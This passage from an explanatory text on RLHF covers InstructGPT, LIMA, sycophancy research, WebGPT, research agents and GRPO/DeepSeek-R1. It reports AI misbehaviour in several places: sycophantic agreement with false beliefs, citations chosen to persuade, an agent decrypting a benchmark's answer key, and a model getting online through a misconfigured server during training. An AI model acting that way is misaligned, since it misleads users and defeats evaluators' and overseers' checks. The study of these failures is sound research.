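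Some of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes may have come from the feedback. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

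All this took little computing compared with pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9, and RL took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining figure. Adding the pretraining text had roughly doubled the time RL took. This small amount of extra training, then, helped OpenAI's customers more than making the model 100 times larger. These figures leave out the contractors' labour, which is harder to scale than computing.

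### The alignment tax

RL on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use models without this training. The table shows the largest models' scores when the prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RL without pretraining text | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
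|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (overlap with a reference translation) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the lost performance, but not all of it. Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

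OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Raising β to as much as 100 times its usual value never fully restored the lost abilities, and it sharply reduced the reward. One reason may be that the penalty is computed only on the policy's own answers to customers' prompts, which seldom require the skills that these tests measure. The pretraining text covers a far wider range of material.

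The pretraining term seems to have made the models less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model answered 31% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and RL without the pretraining text raised this to 55%. With the pretraining text, it fell back to 30%, probably because that text contains the misconceptions the test covers. In the largest model, the term lowered the score by only four points.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found the same trade-off in later models, where more reward during RLHF came with more forgetting.

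### Whose preferences?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a small group of contractors. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%), and about three quarters were under 35. The contractors followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The requests came from customers, most of whom had joined through a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

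When goals conflicted, OpenAI instructed the labellers producing training data to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness. It reversed this order for the final evaluation. The resulting model did what people asked, even when they asked for harmful text. When a prompt called for respectful language, an automatic classifier gave InstructGPT's text a lower toxicity score than GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.23). When the prompt called for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's score was much higher (0.40 against 0.29).

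Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. A perfect model of the majority view would predict 84% of individual choices if every comparison split labellers in the same proportion, but only 73% if labellers were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the labellers whose comparisons they were trained on, so they may have had little room to improve.

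To test whether the preferences were specific to those labellers, the researchers divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy at predicting the fifth group's preferences fell only slightly, to 69.6%. A separate set of labellers, who had supplied no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the usual rate. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised individual labellers' tastes. But the new labellers came from the same hiring companies, so their preferences are weak evidence of what people with different backgrounds would prefer. Most comparisons also had only one labeller, which hid disagreements between labellers.

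### How many demonstrations are enough?

A year later, a team led by Meta AI proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. If so, they argued, a small number of examples should be enough for this later training.

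"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without RL. The researchers took 750 from online sources, mainly highly rated answers on question-and-answer sites and how-to articles, and wrote most of the rest themselves in a consistent style. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

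Other tests supported the same conclusion. LIMA was first trained without any example conversations, and 15 of its 42 replies in test conversations failed. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training set, only 1 of 46 replies failed. In tests of a smaller model, graded by ChatGPT, using up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve the answers, but filtering the examples for quality did.

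LIMA's result against DaVinci003 does not show that RLHF is unnecessary, because the two systems started from different base models. InstructGPT gives a fairer comparison, since its SFT and RL versions both started from GPT-3, and the RL version performed clearly better. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. An unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could produce a poor answer, and LIMA gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 malicious requests.

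A more serious objection is that people comparing answers may notice style more than correctness. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers side by side, using the same instructions as in LIMA's own evaluation, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. It was evidently rewarding a chatbot's style over correct arithmetic.

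Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors nearly stopped declining after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew, and accuracy followed a power law. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports a similar division. Superficial changes alone made a base model's answers safe and non-toxic, but left a performance gap on mathematics and factual questions.

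Part of this dispute is about what it means for a model to "have" an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that can be measured, at least roughly:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with parameters θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all of which count towards its length. On this view, a model has already learned a task in pretraining if a short program is enough to get a high score from it. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper bound. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, was enough to get strong performance from a model. Getting the best results from a model that had only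 been pretrained typically took a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and further training cut this by several orders of magnitude.

This explains both sets of results. LIMA's examples brought out a style of answering that the model could already produce with little prompting, whereas the mathematical ability was present but took much more information to bring out. Demonstrations can also leave the harder learning to RL. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that examples teaching a model of about a billion parameters only the form of a solution were enough for RL to improve its reasoning afterwards. A thousand demonstrations may therefore be plenty for a pleasant assistant or as a starting point for RL, but far too few for a model that has to learn a difficult skill by imitation alone.

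### ChatGPT and Anthropic's assistants

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used InstructGPT's method with data in the form of conversations. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to the same format. To get training data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers talk to the chatbot, picked one of its replies at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It repeated the cycle of ranking and PPO several times. The base model was a newer one from the GPT-3.5 series.

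OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and that it stated falsehoods with confidence. Demonstrations could worsen the second problem, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has already learned, but a demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. If a trainer correctly names an obscure composer who never appeared in the model's earlier training data, the model learns to produce a plausible name, whether or not it is right. RL didn't fix this, because the reward had no source of truth beyond the trainers' opinions.

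The AI company Anthropic had been building a similar assistant without human demonstrations, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They started from a language model they had trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Crowd workers chatted with it and chose between two replies at each turn. The first batch of data had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies. For about five weeks, the researchers also retrained the models roughly once a week on fresh comparisons, and workers judged the models noticeably better as a result.

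Separating helpfulness from harmlessness exposed a conflict between the two goals that InstructGPT's training had put aside. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did equally badly at picking the more helpful one. Training on both sets of data largely solved this, and larger reward models performed better on the mixture.

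Anthropic's results on the alignment tax differ from OpenAI's. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an earlier Anthropic paper, had reported that a prompt describing a good assistant lowered small models' scores but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern after RLHF, with the two largest models improving on almost every test that didn't include worked examples. They concluded that there is essentially no tax for large models. At OpenAI, however, RL without the pretraining text lowered the largest model's score on SQuADv2 by 18 points and the smallest model's by only 11. The two companies mostly used different tests, but both included HellaSwag, on which Anthropic's large models improved and OpenAI's got worse. Whether there is a tax evidently depends on more than model size, probably including the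 choice of data and starting model.

### Flattery

Anthropic's crowd workers rarely checked facts, and Bai and colleagues noticed that the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model developed a similar weakness. In one example about US presidential elections, it strongly favoured a polished explanation with errors over an honest admission of ignorance.

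People also tend to like being agreed with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants consistently showed sycophancy, giving answers that matched users' apparent beliefs even when those beliefs were false. In existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

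Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild preference of this kind can become a strong tendency. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, and 62% of the time labellers prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the mistake, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If all agreeing replies have the same reward, and so do all corrections, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/β).

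| Chance of agreeing before RL | After RL, β = 1 | After RL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 60% |

A model that almost never agrees with the mistake is fairly safe under gentle optimisation, but strong optimisation can overcome even that.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or doubts a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so human feedback favours the truth more often than not. Where agreement scored higher, best-of-n selection made replies more sycophantic as n grew, and on the other questions it made them less so. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT version. The study cites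 OpenAI's explanation of a regression in 2025, which OpenAI attributed to putting too much weight on short-term signs of what users liked.

The reward can't be the whole explanation, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models through SFT and preference training to the released product. The tendency to abandon a stated answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later version. Those versions included models at the SFT stage, so demonstrations may already teach a model to give way. When the user named an alternative, most of these models also gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones, perhaps because the objection itself changes which reply the model predicts.

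These studies count how often a model agrees or backs down, which isn't quite the same as measuring flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that sycophancy research doesn't test whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. The distinction matters more for questions of taste or politics than when the user is plainly wrong about a fact, as in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

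Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief, and they prove which penalty stops RL from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy least. They haven't tested it in training. The penalty would require a program that detects when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's.

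## Searching the web with human feedback: WebGPT

Checking facts is slow, and a reward model trained on unchecked judgments can learn to favour answers that merely sound right. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried to address this by training GPT-3 to look things up in a web browser and cite the passages it relied on, so that people could check an answer against its sources instead of researching the question themselves. *WebGPT* combined pretraining, behaviour cloning and a reward model, then compared RL with best-of-n as ways of using the reward model.

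### A browser made of text

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the researchers built a text-based web browser for it. At each step, the model reads a description of the browser's current state and writes one command.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Opens a numbered link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
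| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll up, scroll down, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the last one |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and starts writing the answer |
| End: nonsense, or controversial | Stops without answering |

Anything else the model writes has no effect but still counts as an action. In the main tests, browsing stopped after 100 actions, or earlier if the model ended it or had collected the maximum length of quotations.

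Each command started from a fresh prompt, and the model's only memory of earlier steps was what the description of the browser's state recorded. This kept prompts short, which suited GPT-3, whose context window held only 2,048 tokens.

Nakano and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The first command searches for "how to train crows to bring you gifts". The second opens a page from a birdwatching blog, the third saves a sentence stating that only crows and their relatives are known to give gifts to humans, and the fourth returns to the search results. The next prompt contains the question, the saved sentence with its source, the four past actions, the text of the search results and a note that 96 actions are left. The saved sentence doesn't explain how to train a crow, so a sensible next command would open the first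 result, a guide to making friends with crows.

When browsing ends, the model receives only the question and the numbered quotations it collected, and writes an answer that cites them by number. One question, which the researchers picked at random, was why people decided that certain words were "bad". The largest WebGPT model collected five quotations, three of them from a single Vermont Public Radio page. It answered that there is no single reason, because each word has its own history and its meaning varies between cultures and families, and cited the second quotation. It added that such words tend to concern bathroom functions or insult people's religion, skin colour, ability or gender, and cited the third. Both statements closely paraphrase the radio page. The answer didn't cite the other three quotations.

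Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the browser also had to prevent copying. It removed search results from Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, and blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or the reference answer.

### Checking support instead of truth

Nakano and colleagues asked labellers comparing two answers to judge whether each claim was supported, meaning that it was common knowledge or that a reliable reference backed it up. The labellers did not have to find out which answer was true. They rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked the support for each claim, and then gave an overall verdict. Unsupported claims counted against an answer more than anything else, even failing to answer the question.

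The researchers argue that checking claims against cited passages makes feedback more accurate, because it is much easier than investigating the claims from scratch. It should also make feedback more consistent, since everyone follows the same procedure. Labellers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, about the same rate as in the InstructGPT project, where most tasks did not involve checking references. The researchers did not report a rate for answers without citations, so the effect of citations on agreement is unknown.

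A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. One of OpenAI's human demonstrators, answering the question about bad words, wrote that a certain racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", which would be at least 20,000 years. The phrase came from the Dictionary.com page the demonstrator cited, so a labeller who checked only for support would probably have accepted the claim.

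### Demonstrations and comparisons

Behaviour cloning had to come before RL because GPT-3 could read and summarise but had not learned the format of the browser's commands. RL alone would have had almost no successful attempts to reinforce. Contractors answered 6,209 questions using a graphical version of the browser, with the same information and nearly the same actions as the model had. The model then learned to predict their commands.

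The contractors also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the demonstrations took roughly 1,550 hours in total and the comparisons 3,600. OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most with university degrees, and five of them provided about half of the data.

The reward model started from the cloned model and learned from about 16,000 of the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. When labellers called two answers equally good, training counted the tie as half a vote for each, which pushes their scores together. The researchers discarded the rest of the labellers' detailed ratings because also training the reward model to predict some of them hadn't made it more accurate.

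The researchers used PPO for RL, with the reward model's score given at the end of each episode and a KL penalty for moving away from the cloned model. Differences in reward depended slightly more on the final answer than on the browsing, even though browsing took many more steps, so the model wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations after each episode. This roughly halved the number of browsing episodes needed to reach a given level of performance.

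In the alternative, best-of-n, the cloned model researched and answered a question up to 64 times, and the reward model chose one of the answers. OpenAI found that more attempts were worthwhile for larger models. It settled on 4 attempts for its model with 760 million parameters, 16 for the one with 13 billion and 64 for the one with 175 billion.

### How good the answers were

| Comparison between 175-billion-parameter models, or with people | How often labellers preferred the first |
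|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best-of-64 against the cloned model | 68% |
| RL against the cloned model | 58% |

The result against the demonstrators is the most informative, because both sides used the same browser, cited sources and tried to meet similar criteria. Nakano and colleagues take the 56% win rate as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them. They add that an imitator could in principle win by being more consistent than its teachers, but the other figures make that explanation unlikely here. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 56% win rate over the demonstrators is a lead of 0.24, and a 68% win rate over the cloned model is a lead of 0.75. The cloned model should therefore trail the demonstrators by about 0.51 and win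 only 37% of comparisons. This assumes that preferences fit a single scale, but it suggests that imitation alone fell well short of the demonstrators and that choosing among many attempts made up the difference.

The Reddit answers were easier to beat. For the question about bad words, the top-voted reply just recommended a podcast. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. The answers still differed in style, and many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort replies. But an earlier system for the same questions had beaten the Reddit answers only 23% of the time.

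A separate test on TriviaQA shows more directly what searching added. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 TriviaQA questions, once with the cloned WebGPT model's answers to read and once without. Accuracy was 69.5% with those answers and 58.7% without. On questions where neither the question nor the answer appeared in the dataset's training set, the scores were 52.4% and 39.0%, so the advantage was larger where memorised answers were less likely to help.

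On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. All three WebGPT models beat every GPT-3 model on both measures. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3. The comparison is a little uneven, because people judged WebGPT's answers and a program judged GPT-3's. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, which accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty. These counted as true but uninformative.

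WebGPT also answered almost every question, whereas GPT-3, given a prompt designed to discourage false answers, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of them. WebGPT's answers varied in quality. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it mentioned cuts and angry bystanders rather than bad luck. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

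### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

RL and best-of-64 sampling both optimised the same reward model, but best-of-64 improved on the cloned model by much more. Combining them was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 may have worked better than RL. It uses 64 times as much computation on each question, which may itself help. The web is also unpredictable, and a model making one attempt has to guess which pages will be useful. With 64 attempts, it can visit many more sites, and the reward model can then judge the results. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from cloned models and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for RL to exploit than for best-of-n. RL also has many settings to adjust, while best-of-n has almost none.

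The third reason is consistent with how far each method moved from the cloned model. The researchers stopped RL for the largest model at a KL distance of about 12 per episode, while best-of-64 moves 3.2 by the earlier formula. RL moved nearly four times as far, which gave it more scope for overoptimisation, and achieved less than half the gain on the Bradley–Terry scale.

RL and best-of-n may have combined poorly because RL makes a model's attempts more alike, so best-of-n gains less from choosing among 64 of them. If both methods also exploit the same errors in the reward model, applying the second adds more error than quality.

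RL's measured advantage over cloning also depended on how well the cloned model was tuned. The advantage was much larger at first. The researchers then adjusted the cloned model's number of passes through the demonstrations and its sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. These changes alone closed much of the gap. Without them, the researchers could have credited RL with an improvement that better-tuned cloning would also have produced.

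WebGPT also allows a rough estimate of how many demonstrations it would take to match the gain from comparisons. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13. If that trend continued, matching best-of-64's lead of 0.75 would take nearly six doublings, or around 340,000 demonstrations and more than 80,000 hours of work. The comparisons took about 3,600 hours. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and best-of-64 also needs extra computation for every question. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that after the first few thousand demonstrations, the contractors' time was better spent comparing answers.

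Best-of-64 takes a lot of computation to run, so RL may still suit a product better. The researchers found RL useful when little computation was available for each question.

### What citations do not fix

WebGPT's training rewards references that labellers find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. OpenAI warned that a sufficiently capable model would choose sources for their effect on people, and saw early signs of this in WebGPT. The model usually accepted the assumptions in a question and found passages that supported them. If someone asks why a false claim is true, the model can support its answer with citations from a page that makes the same claim.

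To test this, Nakano and colleagues took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For example, a sceptical question was "Could the moon landing really be fake?" and an affirming one was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions tended to get less accurate answers from models of all three sizes. But the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and larger models did so more consistently. The researchers found no clear evidence that the wording affected whether an answer endorsed or rejected a belief. The experiment had only 20 questions of each kind, so its results are only suggestive.

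WebGPT's use of unreliable sources was a more definite weakness. On questions like those it had trained on, its answers were about as accurate as the demonstrators'. But on the tricky questions in TruthfulQA, it sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. The researchers suggest training on similar questions. WebGPT also made errors when paraphrasing or combining sound passages, and labellers found the subtle ones hard to spot.

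Citations can make these mistakes more harmful, because an answer with numbered references seems authoritative even when it is wrong. To counter one-sided evidence, the researchers proposed debate, in which models are trained to find evidence for and against a claim so that a person can see what a single model might have left out.

DeepMind developed two related systems in 2022. GopherCite, by Jacob Menick and colleagues, had 280 billion parameters and used human preferences to learn to support its answers with exact quotations from search results. Raters found its answers satisfactory on 80% of a sample from Natural Questions and 67% of a sample from ELI5. When it declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%, which suggests that WebGPT lost some accuracy by answering nearly every question. Sparrow, by Amelia Glaese and colleagues,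 added search to a chatbot. People judged separately which reply they preferred and whether a reply broke particular rules, such as the one against claiming to be human. Sparrow's evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time, and it broke a rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. Both systems made answers easier to check, but Menick and colleagues gave the same warning after testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, that evidence can support a false claim.

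### Research agents after WebGPT

Today's research agents still search, read and search again before answering, as WebGPT did, but many learn from a different reward. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained one without asking people to compare answers. They had an existing research agent write questions about a collection of documents, along with verifiers that check whether an answer is right. They then used RL to train a new agent, rewarding it when its answers passed the checks.

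The change suits longer research, because one attempt by a modern agent can involve hundreds of searches, and a person would need a long time to compare two such attempts. Well-chosen citations can also have less influence on a verifier than on a person, provided that the verifier tests whether the answer is correct. But a person or model has to be able to recognise a correct answer. That is easier for a date or a company's revenue than for an explanation of why some words are rude, so answers to the sort of question WebGPT was built for are among the hardest to reward in this way.

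Chen and colleagues also replaced the live web during training with a local collection of documents, to which they added web pages that an agent would be likely to look for.

| | Training on the live web | Training in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searches | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Time spent waiting for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web afterwards | 35.4% | 38.2% |

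Before training, accuracy was 27.5%. Chen and colleagues tested three areas (general search, finance and science) and concluded that training in simulation matched live training. Their final agent has only 4 billion parameters but beat the other open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks.

A common test for such agents is BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2025, the company's Deep Research agent answered about half of the questions correctly. By July 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum, according to figures published by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models (Kimi, 2026).

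| Model | BrowseComp score, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |

The order of the top models means little, because Moonshot took its rivals' scores from the rivals' own announcements and Kimi K3's score depends on how the surrounding software handles a long search. The 91.2% comes from a set-up that condenses the model's history once it reaches 300,000 tokens, which is similar to WebGPT's summaries but leaves room for much more text. With a million-token window and no condensing, the same model scored 90.4%.

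An agent can also score well by finding the test's answer key. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that BrowseComp's answers have leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, so an agent may come across them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 even worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. WebGPT's filter for pages that repeated ten words of the question would have caught some simple leaks, but it was not designed for a model that deliberately looks for the answer key.

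BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find an obscure fact. Even an uncontaminated score would not show whether the agent shares WebGPT's main weakness, giving one-sided accounts of disputed subjects.

### Live web access during training

WebGPT used the live web both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues saw a risk in this, because actions on the web can have real effects. If the model could fill in forms, for example, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Even if no demonstrator had shown it how, it could make such an edit by chance during RL, and a high reward would then make it more likely to do so again.

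The WebGPT researchers considered the danger from the model itself very low because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and its abilities seemed far below what it would need to get around those limits. But they argued that more capable models should require stronger evidence of safety, even for web access during training. They also suggested tripwires, which are tests to detect early when a model is trying to exploit its access.

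There is a reasonable case against strictly limiting a model's web access, and it is strongest when models are weak, as WebGPT was. Web access makes a model more useful, and a model capable of serious harm through a browser might find another route without one. Small failures during training can also teach developers about a problem while little is at stake. These arguments are much weaker once a model can do lasting damage before anybody notices.

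*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI decided to remove live web access from all training of its most advanced models. The models now search a cached copy of the web. OpenAI cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and said the rule would stay until better safeguards existed. A month earlier, one of its models had used a misconfigured server to get online during a training run. Anthropic had cut live internet access from its internal evaluations on 9 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* placed sandboxes, which isolate a model from outside systems, first in a series of defences running from research to public release.

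The decision applies the principle that WebGPT's developers had set out five years earlier, although it came after a model had got online. The incident also supports part of the case against relying on limits, since a restriction is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and OpenAI acknowledges that complete isolation is not yet possible. However, if the results from Chen and colleagues' small agent hold for much larger ones, training on stored pages need not make a model worse at searching the live web. Training this way also removes the incentive behind the Wikipedia example, because a model that can only read a stored copy cannot benefit from editing the original.

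## Rewards computed automatically, and whether they add new abilities

A reward model estimates what a person would think of an answer. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead. It can compare the result of a calculation with the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes a set of tests. Researchers call the outcome a verifiable reward, and training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A confident tone or a long list of references does not raise the score, which depends only on the check. Checking also takes few enough resources for a model to learn from millions of attempts.

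The method comes from game-playing agents. AlphaGo Zero's only reward was the result of the game, which a program can work out from the rules of Go.

Researchers applied this kind of training to language models much later because of the exploration problem. A base model has to get some answers right before rewards can improve it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek ran into this problem while developing its R1 models. The company's early RL runs used models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and tested them on AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Neither model improved meaningfully, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The same kind of training worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

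Pretraining on the right material can apparently make up partly for a model's small size. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME after RL, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version.

### How GRPO weights a group of answers

DeepSeek trained these models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. Each answer's weight in the update is

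A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one problem and three are correct. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The update raises the probability of every token in the three correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other five. Because the reward doesn't identify which tokens made an answer correct, the tokens in an unnecessary paragraph get the same weight as those in the crucial step.

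| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success among eight attempts gets a large weight. But the model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one batch can move the policy, and it usually includes a KL penalty. It differs from PPO mainly in how it estimates the typical reward. PPO trains another network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That is hard for long reasoning, because later steps may correct an earlier mistake. GRPO instead compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of its group, so it doesn't need the extra network. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO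 did considerably worse with a common default setting but nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages therefore seem to be that it needs less computing power and is easier to use.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI had used large-scale RL to train it to write out its intermediate reasoning, in a long chain of thought, before answering. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a December version of o1 was right 79.2% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

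DeepSeek matched this in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone could download, and explained how it had trained the model. *Nature* published the study that September.

DeepSeek trained a sister model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning on demonstrations. It prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers. The reward weighted correct answers and correct formatting equally. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. It also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in long training runs.

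In each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it produced 5.3 million answers, about 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's RL stage. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. They estimated that this RL run cost $202,000, assuming each processor rented for $2 an hour and excluding the cost of pretraining the base model.

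R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present these changes as the model developing its own reasoning strategies, since nobody had shown it how to check its work.

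That is partly right, but two details weaken it. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so some of the late change may reflect the higher limit. Also, although R1-Zero was not fine-tuned on demonstrations, its base model's pretraining certainly included many examples of worked reasoning, some from web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The Qwen2-Math experiment is useful here because its base model came out before o1, so it could not have learned o1's style of reasoning from the web.

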